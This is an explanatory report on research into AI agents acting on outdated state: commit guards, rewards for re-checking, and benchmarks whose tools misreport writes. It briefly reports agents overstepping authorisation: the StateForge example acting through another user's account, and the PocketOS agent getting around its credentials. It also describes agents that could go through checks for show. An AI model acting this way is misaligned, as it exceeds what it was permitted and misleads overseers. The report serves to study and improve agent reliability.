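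Researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to test three remedies for the gap between a check and the action that follows it. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such gaps reduced the number of plans containing one only from 55 to 53. A monitor that judged risk from tool descriptions detected 14% of the risky sequences in the agent's own plans. Merging two calls into one tool cut the average time between the read and the follow-up in the messaging tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call.

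All three remedies together lowered the share of runs with a gap from 12% to 8%. Lilienthal and Hong do not reconcile that 12% with their much higher hand count, so the reduction in the gap's length is the more reliable result. But merging calls into one tool that reads the bank's record and immediately cancels with B gives the model no chance to notice anything unexpected in the record, so somebody has to write the right condition for cancelling into the tool.

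*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites that change while the agent is planning. In one case, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has read it. All ten agents failed every case in which a value changed or a code expired. Three coped when only the layout moved, because they select a button by its identity rather than its screen position. The researchers timed the changes on the constructed pages to fall between the agent's check and its next action, so the results show that these agents lack protection against such changes, but not how often the changes cause failures on ordinary pages.

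Jiang and colleagues added a program that records page changes while an agent plans and checks the record immediately before each action. The agent acted wrongly in all 14 cases without the program and in none with it, over ten runs of each. The program left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action, compared with about ten seconds of planning, and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Telling the agent in its prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

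The program stops the action and alerts the user whenever it has recorded a relevant change. As a result, an agent that avoids buying the wrong ticket may fail to buy one at all. Advertisements that refresh by themselves can also stop the action unnecessarily.

### Reading the screen too early

An agent can also check too soon after its own last action. If it clicks "Cancel order" and immediately takes a screenshot, it may see a half-loaded page and conclude that the click failed. Most harnesses guard against this with a fixed wait, which ranges from 0 to 10 seconds in OSWorld's official scripts. But Su and colleagues found that no single wait suits every step. Half of the screens settled within 1.22 seconds, while one in a hundred took about 16 seconds or longer.

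The NightWatch system adds a small model that watches the screen while the main model works. It answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared, whether the page is still loading, and whether the button the agent is about to click is still there. Depending on the answers, simple rules interrupt the main model's reasoning, discard an outdated action, or prompt the agent to look because the screen has settled. A page can stop changing briefly before it finishes loading, so the researchers trained the small model on recordings that showed what the screen did next.

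On 100 OSWorld tasks with a large model, NightWatch cut the share of steps based on premature readings from 9.6% to 2.6%, and on stale readings from 17.4% to 8.3%. The stale figures count any significant change on the screen, but changes at the spot where the agent was about to act occurred in only 1.2% of steps without NightWatch and 0.8% with it. Most changes had nothing to do with the action, which fits the small difference in task success (66.3% without NightWatch, 68.0% with it). NightWatch more clearly improved speed, cutting the time spent outside the main model's reasoning by a third.

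On 49 web tasks with screens that changed more often, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with NightWatch, although results varied by four to five points between runs. In 21 of these tasks, the agent failed every time with or without NightWatch. The agent took about nine seconds to generate each action, and the screen often changed faster than that, which made any observation out of date before the agent could act.

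A simpler safeguard, which cancelled a click if enough pixels had changed, lowered the success rate on the web tasks from 39.5% to 33.3%. It did worst on live dashboards and brief notifications, because it could not tell a routine refresh from a change that made the click wrong.

### Which changes should stop an action

Business records raise the same difficulty. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and waits for approval. Meanwhile, the customer's display name may change, the limit may fall to £90 or £50, or a colleague may issue the refund. The paper calls each of these a version conflict, because it changes a record the agent has read. Only the fall to £50 and the colleague's refund are also decision conflicts, which remove the justification for the agent's refund.

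A commit guard is a condition that the system tests at the moment an action takes effect, and that blocks the action if it fails. The system tests the condition and makes the change in one indivisible operation, so nothing covered by the condition can change in between. Designers can choose among three kinds:

- A whole-system guard blocks the action if anything anywhere has changed since the agent's reading.
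- A record guard blocks the action if the record that the agent read has changed. Many databases give each record a version number that rises with every change, and the guard compares the numbers.
- A fact guard blocks the action only if one of the facts that make it safe no longer holds.

If B's system offered such guards for cancellations, they would respond as follows.

| Change at B since the agent's reading | Whole-system guard | Record guard | Fact guard |
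|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer places an order | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| B corrects a phone number on the standby order | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| B ships the standby order | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

### The ShiftGuard experiment

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these guards in a test called ShiftGuard. It covers 16 operations on computer systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting an approved role. They ran the operations on a real PostgreSQL database while a second program changed the data between the last check and the write. They tested each method on 3,520 scripted decisions. In 1,600 the change made the action unsafe, in 1,600 it was harmless, and in 320 nothing changed.

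| Method | Unsafe actions, share of all decisions | Harmless changes that led to a block | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without looking | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Look, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Whole-system guard | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Record guard | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Fact guard | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

The agent carried out all 1,600 actions that had become unsafe, whether it looked in a separate step before writing or did not look at all. The guards blocked all of these actions. The record guard's 80% follows from the mix of cases, since four-fifths of the harmless changes were to the record itself.

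The check did so badly because the researchers forced every change into a gap of less than a millisecond. In another test, changes arrived at random times while simulated agents paused to think. With sixteen programs changing the data, a change came before about 11% of direct writes when the pause was 0.05 seconds, and before about 74% when it was 0.3 seconds. Up to 66% of those writes were unsafe. Checking just before the write kept unsafe writes to 0.2% or less. A late check therefore removes nearly all of the risk when changes arrive at random. A guard is still worth having for an agent that makes thousands of writes, or for a single write whose failure would be disastrous.

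The random test also shows that an overly strict guard can prevent a lot of work. In the busiest setting, with 70% of the changes harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the fact guard, 33.5% with the record guard and 3.5% with the whole-system guard.

A record guard can fail if the model supplies the version number. The small open models in the study sometimes wrote the wrong number in their requests, and after a change that number could match the record's new version. This let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions. The rate was 14.7% for Phi-4-mini, which misstated the version in 43.7% of its proposals. No unsafe writes got through when the harness saved the number at the time of reading. As with idempotency keys, it is safer to have the harness supply the number.

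### Dangers that nobody declared

The fact guard did so well because the researchers had listed the right facts for every operation. They then tested five dangers that were missing from the lists:

- A new job had started to use the file that the agent was about to delete.
- The approval for a role had expired.
- Somebody had already put a newer snapshot of the data into use.
- Another program was already replacing the same password or key.
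- The quota for extra computing power had run out.

The fact guard let the action through in all 100 trials, 20 for each danger. The record guard and the whole-system guard stopped three of the five dangers because they compare versions, which works even if nobody has foreseen why a change matters. Both missed the new use of the file and the exhausted quota, which the database stored in separate tables that neither guard covered.

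A record guard offers some protection against unexpected changes but raises more false alarms. It works well for deleting a file that nobody has edited in months, since it will rarely block the deletion without reason. If colleagues update the record every minute, the guard could stop the agent from ever finishing, so a careful list of facts to check would work better.

Adding a missing fact to the list can be harder than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues changed the deletion step so that it first checked for new uses of the file. The check caught uses that were already saved, but in all 100 trials it missed one that another program was saving at the same moment. The deletion became safe only after they made both programs lock the same record first, so that one had to wait for the other.

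### Facts held by another company

Another problem with the supplier plan is that B's system could check whether the standby order is still open, but not whether A still has the money, because the bank holds that information.

Lyu and colleagues tested a similar case by lowering the refund limit, which was stored separately from the order, after their system had approved a refund. A guard on the order alone let the refund through in all 100 repetitions, and a guard on both the order and the limit blocked it in all 100. But a guard on both works only if the system that issues the refund can test them together, and no ordinary transaction spans a bank and a parts supplier.

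The harness can still read the bank's record immediately before it sends the cancellation, which leaves a gap of perhaps a fraction of a second. Even with no gap, the bank could return the money an hour after the cancellation. If returns usually arrive within two or three business days, as with Stripe, and B will keep the standby order open that long for a small fee, waiting protects the firm better than any check made when it cancels. Alternatively, B might accept a cancellation that takes effect in three days and that the firm can withdraw until then.

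### Dividing the work between the agent and the guard

The agent uses what it observes to plan its next step. If it discovers in time that A has not been paid, it can pay again, ask A for new account details or keep the order with B. A guard runs just before an action and can only allow or block it. It cannot choose an alternative, and it may never run if the agent has already chosen a bad plan.

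In the supplier case, the agent would read the bank's record, A's stock and the standby order, decide to cancel, and list the facts the decision depends on. The harness would save those facts with the records' version numbers. When the manager approves, the harness would read the facts again and send B the cancellation. If B's system accepts conditions, the cancellation would apply only if the order has not changed.

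Lyu and colleagues built a system along these lines, ATR. It rechecks only the conditions that a change could affect, then keeps the action, refreshes a minor detail, sends the agent back to replan, or blocks the action. In 84,000 runs with harmless changes, a rule that replanned after any version change discarded every action, while ATR discarded none. However, developers wrote all the conditions, and no language model took part. When the researchers randomly removed the link between a critical fact and the action in 10% of unsafe cases, ATR let through 9.97% of the unsafe actions. An agent that writes its own conditions would have to be very thorough to match the published results.

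The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues blocked four small models from taking actions that had become unsafe, so retrying would have been a mistake.

| What the model learned after the block | Tried again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A required condition had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
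| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

A refusal should give the agent a fresh observation and the reason its action was blocked. Browsers currently have no general way to make a click conditional. Jiang and colleagues propose letting an agent submit a click together with the details it depends on, such as the identity of the button. The browser would carry out the click only if those details still held, and would otherwise return an error that prompts the agent to look at the page again.

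## Training agents to look again

A guard can block a bad action, but in most harnesses the model still decides whether to look at the world again. Developers shape such decisions partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual scoring methods give an agent little reason to check what its actions did, and some discourage checking.

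### Why ordinary training discourages checks

Suppose a developer trains the purchasing agent in a simulator where every transfer reaches A and nobody else changes anything. After each attempt, a program compares the accounts and orders with the correct result and awards one point for a match. The agent gets the point whether or not it queries the bank before cancelling the standby order. The chance of a fault in the simulator is zero, so under the earlier rule for a single check, looking is worth nothing, however large the loss would be in real life.

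A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times. Each attempt gets credit according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, none is above or below average, and the model learns nothing about checking.

With a penalty on length, the model wrongly learns to avoid extra queries. Suppose each tool call lowers the score by 0.01, and all eight attempts in a group succeed, but four include one extra query and so score 0.01 less. GRPO in its usual form subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, so the attempts with the extra query get a credit of −1 and the others get +1. The credits would be the same if those four attempts had failed the task.

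Published training recipes have some of these features. ToolRL rewards a model for calls whose tool names and arguments match a reference, so a sensible extra query earns nothing unless the reference contains it. According to *StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026), EnvFactory compares final states but also matches the agent's steps against a reference and penalises length.

Test results for ToolRL suggest that training on clean examples can make a model slightly worse at handling errors. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested three small models with and without this training. In some tests, the model's first tool call returned an error such as a timeout, and the model had to recover on its next turn. The table shows the share of cases each model got right.

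| Model | Original: no disturbance | Original: after an error | With ToolRL: no disturbance | With ToolRL: after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3% | 36.8% | 70.4% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8% | 37.1% | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% | 34.4% | 62.8% | 33.2% |

The declines after an error are only one to five points, but they occur in all three models while accuracy without errors rises. For a version of the 3B Qwen model trained to imitate clean examples, without reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 59.8% to about 2% after an error. In all these tests the tool reported the error, whereas an agent whose payment fails without an error message has to discover the problem itself.

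### Seeing a result and ignoring it

To benefit from a check, an agent must be able both to make it and to change its plan when the result calls for it. An agent that queries the bank, sees that the payment was returned and cancels the standby order anyway lacks the second skill.

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied failures of the second skill in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The game describes the result of every action, but agents sometimes ignore the description. For example, an agent may see a knife on a countertop and then set off to search for a knife. The researchers collected 100 such cases from trained agents and measured what each agent seemed to believe about the fact it had ignored:

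1. They added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether the key is in the box.
2. They subtracted the model's score for "no" as the first word of its answer from its score for "yes".
3. They subtracted the same difference for the question asked without any history, to remove any bias from the wording.
4. They reversed the sign if the true answer was "no", so that a positive number always meant a correct belief.

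The average was close to zero before the action. It became strongly negative after the agent acted but before it saw the result, and remained negative, though slightly less so, once the agent saw the result. The agents had formed a wrong belief from the action itself and kept it despite contrary feedback, which the researchers call belief inertia. The purchasing agent could likewise conclude that A has the money because it sent the transfer, and then give too little weight to a bank record showing otherwise.

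When the researchers added a correct description of the world to the context, the agents' beliefs became correct and they completed more tasks. The agents could therefore use the description once they accepted it. The experiment doesn't show how common belief inertia is, because the researchers chose cases in which the agent had already ignored what it saw.

The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write three things before its next action: what it expected to happen, whether the observation matches, and a revised summary of the world. After a failed transfer, the agent might write that it expected the payment to appear as completed, that the bank lists it as returned, and that the recipient therefore doesn't have the money.

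Across three benchmarks of household and science tasks, prompting DeepSeek V3.2 to do this raised success by an average of 3.28 percentage points. Training two smaller models to do it raised success by 10.37 points over the same training without it. These experiments used different models, so they don't show that training caused the larger gain. The format seems to matter, since it scored 49.8% on one ALFWorld test, compared with 46.3% for a prompt for repeated reflection that used more tokens.

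One weakness is that the model writes its "expectation" with the new observation already in its context, so it can adjust the expectation to match what it sees. A harness could avoid this by having the model write the expectation before the call runs.

This method trains agents to use the observations they receive but doesn't train them to seek new ones. ALFWorld automatically describes the result of every action, and the researchers kept the ordinary training objectives. A purchasing agent trained this way might respond better to a returned payment, but it would have no new reason to query the bank.

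### LOOKOUT: editing what trained agents see

Agents can score high in ALFWorld with very little observation. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a script that searches places in a fixed order and checks only whether the target object is there. It solved all 134 games in a set that agents had not seen in training. Trained agents don't need to read the description of each place, because the list of permitted actions they receive at every step also reveals whether the object is there. The strongest agent in the study solved 91.8% of these games normally and 74.6% when the researchers blanked out every description.

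Their set of tests, LOOKOUT, edits what an agent sees at a chosen moment and measures its response:

R = σ × [π(A | edited input) − π(A | original input)]

Here π is the probability that the agent chooses an action in the set A. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make those actions more likely and −1 if it should make them less likely. An agent that follows the edit completely scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0.

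In one edit, the researchers replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens." The strongest agent, a 7B model trained with a variant of GRPO, scored 0.03, compared with 0.01 before training. So although training raised its success rate from 18.7% to 91.8%, it did not teach the model to respond to reports of failure. Of the six models tested, only a 1.5B model trained with ordinary GRPO scored above 0.1, at 0.30.

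The researchers also ran whole games in which 30% of the agent's attempts to manipulate objects failed. The strongest agent repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases but solved 87.3% of the games. It usually discovered the failure later, when the game wouldn't permit the next action, which added an average of 7.4 steps per game. The purchasing agent can't rely on such a late warning, because B's website will accept the cancellation whether or not A has been paid.

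The script solved 33.6% of these games when it ignored failures and 100% when it repeated any action that had produced "Nothing happens." This check added fewer than two steps per game. Repeating an action is harmless in this game, but the purchasing agent would need better evidence before paying again.

The trained agents may ignore failures because their actions never failed during training. Chen and Chen suggest testing this by training an agent on games with faults.

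### Training with disturbances

Zhou and colleagues' training recipe, ToolRL-DR, uses 16 of the 22 kinds of disturbance in AgentRobustBench, such as typing errors, decoy tools and misleading descriptions. They left out the other six, which are errors from a running tool, to test whether resilience to one kind of disturbance would carry over to another. They trained the 3B version of Qwen2.5 with the same reward as ToolRL, which is given for the correct tool name and arguments.

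Some resilience carried over. Errors from running tools lowered the model's accuracy by 31.5 points with ToolRL and by 23.1 points with ToolRL-DR, about 27% less. Failed cases fell from 808 to 702. Cases where the model gave up without making another call fell from 380 to about 240, while cases with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had become more persistent.

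Retrying after a timeout can be dangerous. The benchmark gives full marks for a retry with the correct tool and doesn't require the model to check whether the first call took effect. In Li's Limbo experiments, such retries produced duplicate payments. ToolRL-DR could train the wrong response for payments. A safer simulator would include two kinds of timeout, one where the request was lost and one where it succeeded but the reply was lost, and would penalise duplicates.

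### Rewards computed from changes in state

StateForge, the system built by Fei and colleagues, can penalise a duplicate because it compares everything the agent changed with everything it should have changed. The system first carries out a reference plan in a simulated environment and records the difference between the first and last states. A language model writes a task that asks for those changes, and an agent may then reach them by any route. The main part of the reward is

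R = M / (N + U)

N is the number of required changes, M is the number the agent made correctly, and U is a penalty that grows with the size of unwanted changes. The score based on these values makes up 90% of the total reward, and the other 10% is for well-formed calls.

The supplier plan requires three changes: a payment, a cancelled order and an entry in the accounts. Suppose the agent makes all three but pays A twice, and the extra payment creates a record with four fields. Ignoring the bank balance, the reward falls from 1 to 3 / (3 + 4), or about 0.43. A query changes nothing in the environment, so it affects this reward only if it helps the agent avoid or repair a mistake.

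For that to happen, the environment has to contain faults. Fei and colleagues put faults in a third of the demonstrations from which the model first learns by imitation. A program disturbs the environment partway through, for example by overwriting an update the agent has completed, and the agent has to repair the damage. An overwritten update would give the agent a reason to look again. But in their published example, the program removes a user's permission and the next tool call returns an error, so the agent learns of the problem without looking. Fei and colleagues also keep only the most efficient valid demonstration for each task and condition, which probably favours attempts with fewer checks.

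The same example shows another risk of judging by results. The agent finishes the job by acting through a different user's account, and the demonstration counts as a success because the final state is right. The PocketOS agent got around its credentials problem in a similar way. Fei and colleagues warn that reaching the right final state doesn't establish that an action was authorised.

StateForge raised its 4B model's score on simulated customer service tasks from 84.4% to 85.3% after imitation and to 91.2% after reinforcement learning. The demonstrations with faults contributed only 0.4 points of this gain. Most of it came from the reinforcement learning stage, where each attempt starts from a clean copy of the initial state. The results therefore support StateForge as a way to improve task scores, but provide little evidence about whether it teaches agents to look again.

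A comparison of final states also misses harm that the agent later repairs. Suppose it cancels with B, discovers that A was never paid, and persuades B to reinstate the order. The final state may be correct even though the firm spent an hour without a supplier. *Learning What to Change* (2026), a study of agents for education, uses a simulator that saves the state after every tool call, including changes that the agent later overwrites. With such a record, a trainer could penalise the agent for cancelling while A was unpaid, whatever happened afterwards.

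### Rewarding the decision to keep looking

Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB) scores the decision to gather evidence. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, illustrate it with a game in which an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder and can name a cup at any time. After it has lifted cups 1 and 3, the cylinder could be under cup 2 or cup 4. The training works as follows:

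1. The simulator knows the rules of the game, so it can calculate the exact probability of each hiding place from what the agent has seen.
2. A teacher program uses these probabilities to work out the value of answering now and of each possible look.
3. The agent's reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would choose it.
4. The agent tries several actions from the same point, and training favours those with the higher rewards.

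In the example, lifting either remaining cup earns about 0, and naming either one earns −7.42, even if the guess is right. A reward based on the final answer would give a lucky guess full credit. An unnecessary look incurs only a small time penalty, so the agent learns mainly to avoid answering too early.

The researchers trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on visual puzzles and simulated tabletop tasks. Average success rose by 17.1 points across three benchmarks, two of which were not used in training. Rewarding only the outcome on the same training tasks lowered average success by 1.0 point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO, another common method. The share of episodes that ended in a premature answer fell from 69–86%, depending on the model, to 39–42%.

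RLVB mainly trains agents to keep looking when they are unsure. When they had too little evidence and had just written that several answers remained possible, the original models answered anyway on 3 to 68% of turns, and the trained models on 0.1 to 2.2%. The training didn't teach the agents where to look. On the puzzles, the trained models chose one of the best available actions in 40% of situations, compared with 37% for the original models, and each look added about as much information as before.

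Some of the extra looks achieved little. Trained agents often checked again after settling on an answer but before committing to it. When that answer was wrong, they still held it after 66% of these checks. The trained agents also failed to give any answer in 19% of the puzzle episodes, up from 7%, mostly because they kept looking in a game where their moves revealed almost nothing.

Nothing moves in these tasks once an episode begins, so an agent never learns that a reading can go out of date. The method also needs a simulator with known rules. A designer can write them for a simulated bank, but if the bank can return a payment after the agent has looked, the probabilities would have to change over time.

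### Learning which checks to make

VeriCUA offers some evidence on how a model can learn what to check. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a separate verifier that inspects a computer after an agent has finished and decides whether the task succeeded. One model, the Judge, writes a list of checks and decides when to stop. A second model, the Probe, carries out the checks on the live system. The researchers trained only the Judge, using these rewards:

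| Judge's verdict | Without using the Probe | After using the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the Probe always revealed the truth, using it would earn 0.7. Without it, a Judge that is right with probability q earns q − 0.7(1 − q) on average. The Judge should therefore use the Probe when q is below about 82%.

That threshold would be far too low for the purchasing agent. If 1% of payments fail, declaring success without looking earns an average of 0.983, compared with 0.7 for a perfect look. The agent would learn to skip the check before the cancellation because the penalty is the same for a $10,000 error as for a $20 one. A designer who borrows this scheme has to make the penalty depend on the follow-on action.

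The trained Judge's checks are a more useful example to follow. In one case, a verifier had to check whether the Presenter Console was disabled in a presentation program. An untrained Judge stated only that condition, and the Probe spent nine steps without finding the setting. The trained Judge added that the setting was under Tools and then Options, and the Probe found it in two steps. For the payment, an equally specific check would be to find the outgoing transfer with A's invoice number and read its status.

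Training raised the average agreement between a 4B Judge's verdicts and the true outcomes from 69.6% to 74.1% across three benchmarks. The much larger GPT-5.4, given examples but no training, reached 68.7% and used roughly two or more times as many tokens for its checks. The Judge was trained only on desktop tasks but also improved on phone and web tasks.

The researchers then used the verifier's verdicts as rewards for another agent. The share of tasks that this agent solved at least once in four tries rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. However, this agent was still learning from results, and all the checking happened after it had finished. A purchasing agent would have to learn to check for itself before it cancels with B.

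### A proposed training episode

The episode below is an untested proposal that combines parts of these methods. It begins just after the purchasing agent has sent the transfer and received a message that the bank accepted it.

1. The simulator selects one of two worlds. In one the transfer has settled, and in the other the bank has rejected it. Everything the agent has seen so far is identical in both.
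2. The agent goes ahead with the next action, queries the bank, or holds the action and asks a person.
3. If it queries the bank, it receives a reading and chooses again.
4. The trainer scores each choice by its expected cost, calculated from the known probabilities as in RLVB, so that the agent gets no credit for luck.

The costs below use the earlier figures. One payment in 100 fails. A look costs $2, finds 95% of faults and gives a false alarm 2% of the time. Holding a safe action costs $30. If the payment failed, cancelling the standby order costs $10,000 and a wrong note in the accounts costs $20.

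| Choice | Expected cost before the cancellation | Expected cost before the note |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without looking | $100.00 | $0.20 |
| Look, and hold if the reading shows a fault | $7.60 | $2.60 |
| Look, and go ahead whatever the reading shows | $102.00 | $2.20 |
| Hold without looking | $29.70 | $29.70 |

An agent might learn to check for show, querying the bank and then cancelling regardless. This costs $2 more than not looking, so it scores lower. The trainer also scores the choice after the reading separately. When the reading shows a fault, the chance that the payment really failed is about 32%, because some bad readings are false alarms. Cancelling then has an expected cost of about $3,240, compared with about $20 for holding. An agent that looked but ignored the reading would get credit for looking and a heavy penalty for cancelling. Writing "I have verified the payment"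 would earn nothing, because the trainer scores only actions.

The two worlds prevent the agent from learning a fixed routine. If every transfer settled, an agent could learn to query the bank and then always cancel, much as the ALFWorld script followed a set search order. With both worlds, the agent has to choose its action based on the query's result. The simulator can select the failed world half the time to give the agent enough practice with bad readings, while the trainer still calculates costs from the true failure rate of 1%.

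The opposite failure is an agent that checks before everything. The note is there to discourage this, because looking first costs $2.40 more than going ahead. But skipping the check before the cancellation costs $92.40 more than making it. If the trainer used these raw amounts, the second lesson would be almost forty times as strong, and the agent might learn to check every time. The trainer could give the two lessons similar weight by comparing each choice only with others made at the same point and, as GRPO does, dividing by the spread of their scores. Some episodes should also have a bank that guarantees "completed" means paid, so that a check isn't worthwhile even before the cancellation.

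An agent could still pass by learning to query the bank before calling any tool with "cancel" in its name. To prevent this, the trainer could include cancellations that don't depend on a payment and ledger entries that immediately release goods. Stating the failure rate and possible loss in each task, and varying both, would push the agent to weigh them instead of memorising one answer. To teach the agent when to look a second time, other episodes could have the bank return the money after the first look, with a probability that grows with the delay.

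The simulator's rates would still be the hardest part to set accurately. A firm may know how often its transfers fail but is less likely to know how often a supplier runs out of stock after accepting payment. An agent trained on a poor guess would consistently check the wrong things.

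## Testing whether agents look again, and whether it helps

However an agent was trained, its developer needs to test whether it looks again at the right time and whether doing so improves its actions. Most benchmarks compare the final state with the correct one, which can rank a worse agent above a better one.

In the payment example, an agent that never queries the bank before cancelling the standby order makes the right decision in 99% of runs, because only one payment in 100 fails. An agent that always queries the bank and acts on the answer is right in only 98%, because false alarms make it hold about two safe cancellations in every hundred. The second agent's expected loss is less than a tenth of the first's, but it scores lower because the score counts a $30 delay the same as a $10,000 loss. An agent that queries the bank every time but cancels regardless of the answer also scores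 99%.

An extra irreversible action may also not show up in the final state, so Zhu and colleagues keep a full history of effects in their recovery experiments, as Limbo does with its ledger. SafeActBench goes further and requires evidence before each action.

Adding faults to a test doesn't help much if the scoring stays the same. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. A tool may no longer match its documentation, lose part of a request, crash, return results in a new format, or contradict another source. Every task can still be solved, for example by retrying or comparing sources. The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3%, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. GPT-5.4 solved 72.7% of the tasks with changed formats but only 28.3% of those with garbled requests.

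Hints about the fault rescued many failed tasks, and Tian and colleagues attribute the failures more to poor diagnosis than to a lack of tool calls. But they grade only the final answer, so a model that used an unreliable value without checking it and happened to be right gets the same score as one that compared two sources.

### Tools that do not do what they report

An agent learns something from a read-back only if the simulator actually carries out the write. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the descriptions of 34 state-changing tools in four benchmarks with the tools' code. They confirmed seven defects in the tools and one flaw in a grader.

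The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent tries to add something to a record, the harness checks the format of the request and returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully" without changing the record. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent is not told about it.

An agent that reads the record back will therefore find its entry missing. It might reasonably send the request again or report a failure, but the test itself caused the failure. The grader checks the content of the request and treats the success message as evidence that the write happened. None of the 150 tasks that involve a write has a grader that reads the record back.

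Published success rates on these tasks range from 0% to 71.33% across twelve models. These rates measure whether a model wrote the right request, not whether any record changed or whether the model would notice that none had. An agent that checks its work uses extra steps and gets no credit for them. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that the flaw changed any particular published score.

A similar problem affects AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office and banking tasks. According to the description of its tool for cancelling calendar events, cancelled events no longer appear in the calendar, but both tools for finding events still return them. An agent that checks the day's events to confirm a cancellation could conclude that the cancellation had failed. At least five of AgentDojo's 25 state-changing tools behave differently from their descriptions. There may be more, because the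 researchers' checking program missed most of the faults they planted to test it.

A grader can even pass runs that succeed only because a tool is faulty. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench, one tool adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description says the line must be active, but someone had disabled that check in the code. The researchers constructed 1,120 runs that suspend a line, add data and then reactivate the line. The grader passed all of them with the faulty tool and failed all of them after the researchers repaired it. The benchmark's reference solutions never use this sequence, so the result doesn't show how often the defect affects real scores.

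Before testing any model, a designer can catch many such problems by running a script that makes each write and reads it back. The grader should check the stored records instead of the tool's message.

### One reply, two hidden worlds

A test can separate checking from luck by running the same task in two worlds that look identical to the agent. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), the same team that studied recovery, did this in a later benchmark, *AGIBenchmark*. They used twelve tasks with a state-changing operation, such as booking a train or submitting a refund. The first attempt returns a status such as "pending" and a note that the result is unconfirmed. The operation has taken effect in only one of the two worlds.

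Fifteen open-weight models completed 70 of 180 runs when the replies were clear. When the reply was ambiguous, they completed 67 of 180 runs if the operation had taken effect and 14 of 180 if it had not. A benchmark that included only runs where the operation had taken effect would have shown almost no drop in completions.

The ambiguous reply appeared in 310 runs. Agents checked the state of the operation before any retry in 63 runs, retried before checking in 12, and did neither in 235. Agents that did neither succeeded only by luck, reaching the goal in 52 of the 119 runs where the operation had taken effect and in none of the 116 where it had not.

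The two strongest models, versions of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, each completed 11 of the 12 tasks when replies were clear. When replies were ambiguous, they completed 11 and 12 of 24 runs, about what an agent would score by always assuming success. Frontier models in Limbo usually checked when a reply went missing. Those models were stronger, and a timeout may also prompt more checking than the word "pending" does.

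These figures come from one run of each task per model in each world, and Zhu and colleagues devised the classification of checks and retries after collecting the results. A query in the log doesn't prove that the agent understood the reply.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether agents use new information when they don't have to look for it. The agent starts with an outdated fact, and a tool result later includes a notice of the correction. The final task is the same as in the ordinary run. Of the 129 cases that succeeded in the ordinary run, 52 failed in this one, while 20 of the 231 that had failed now succeeded. Some of these changes are chance, but the imbalance suggests that agents often mishandle corrections even when they don't have to look for them.

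### Changes that nobody announces

A bank may return a payment without telling the agent. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested silent changes like this in two office tasks. In one, a clinic session moves to a new location after the agent has read the old one. In the other, an insurer changes its reimbursement limit before the agent approves a claim. The researchers varied what the agent saw just before its final decision.

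| Shown before the decision | Clinic: Claude Opus 5 | Claims: Claude Opus 5 | Claims: Claude Sonnet 5 | Claims: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A reminder to check, with a link | 2 of 16 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| The current value | 15 of 16 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

In the clinic task, Opus 5 could use the new location when it was shown, but even a reminder with a link rarely led to a correct booking. In the claims task, it checked the limit again without help, possibly because the claims instructions mention the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions give no such hint. Testing only one of these tasks would have misled a developer about the other. Agents also had a limited number of actions, so showing the value may have helped partly by saving steps.

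Kadu and colleagues checked the test before they ran any model. They confirmed that the agent would receive the old value before the change, that the change would happen only once, and that the task remained solvable. They also required scripts with a deliberate weakness to fail. After each run, separate code recalculated the verdict from the logs. This process caught 25 of 39 corrupted run records produced by an outside generator, compared with 4 for simple log checks. It missed the other 14, so even a carefully audited test can accept some faulty runs.

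### Measuring what a look adds

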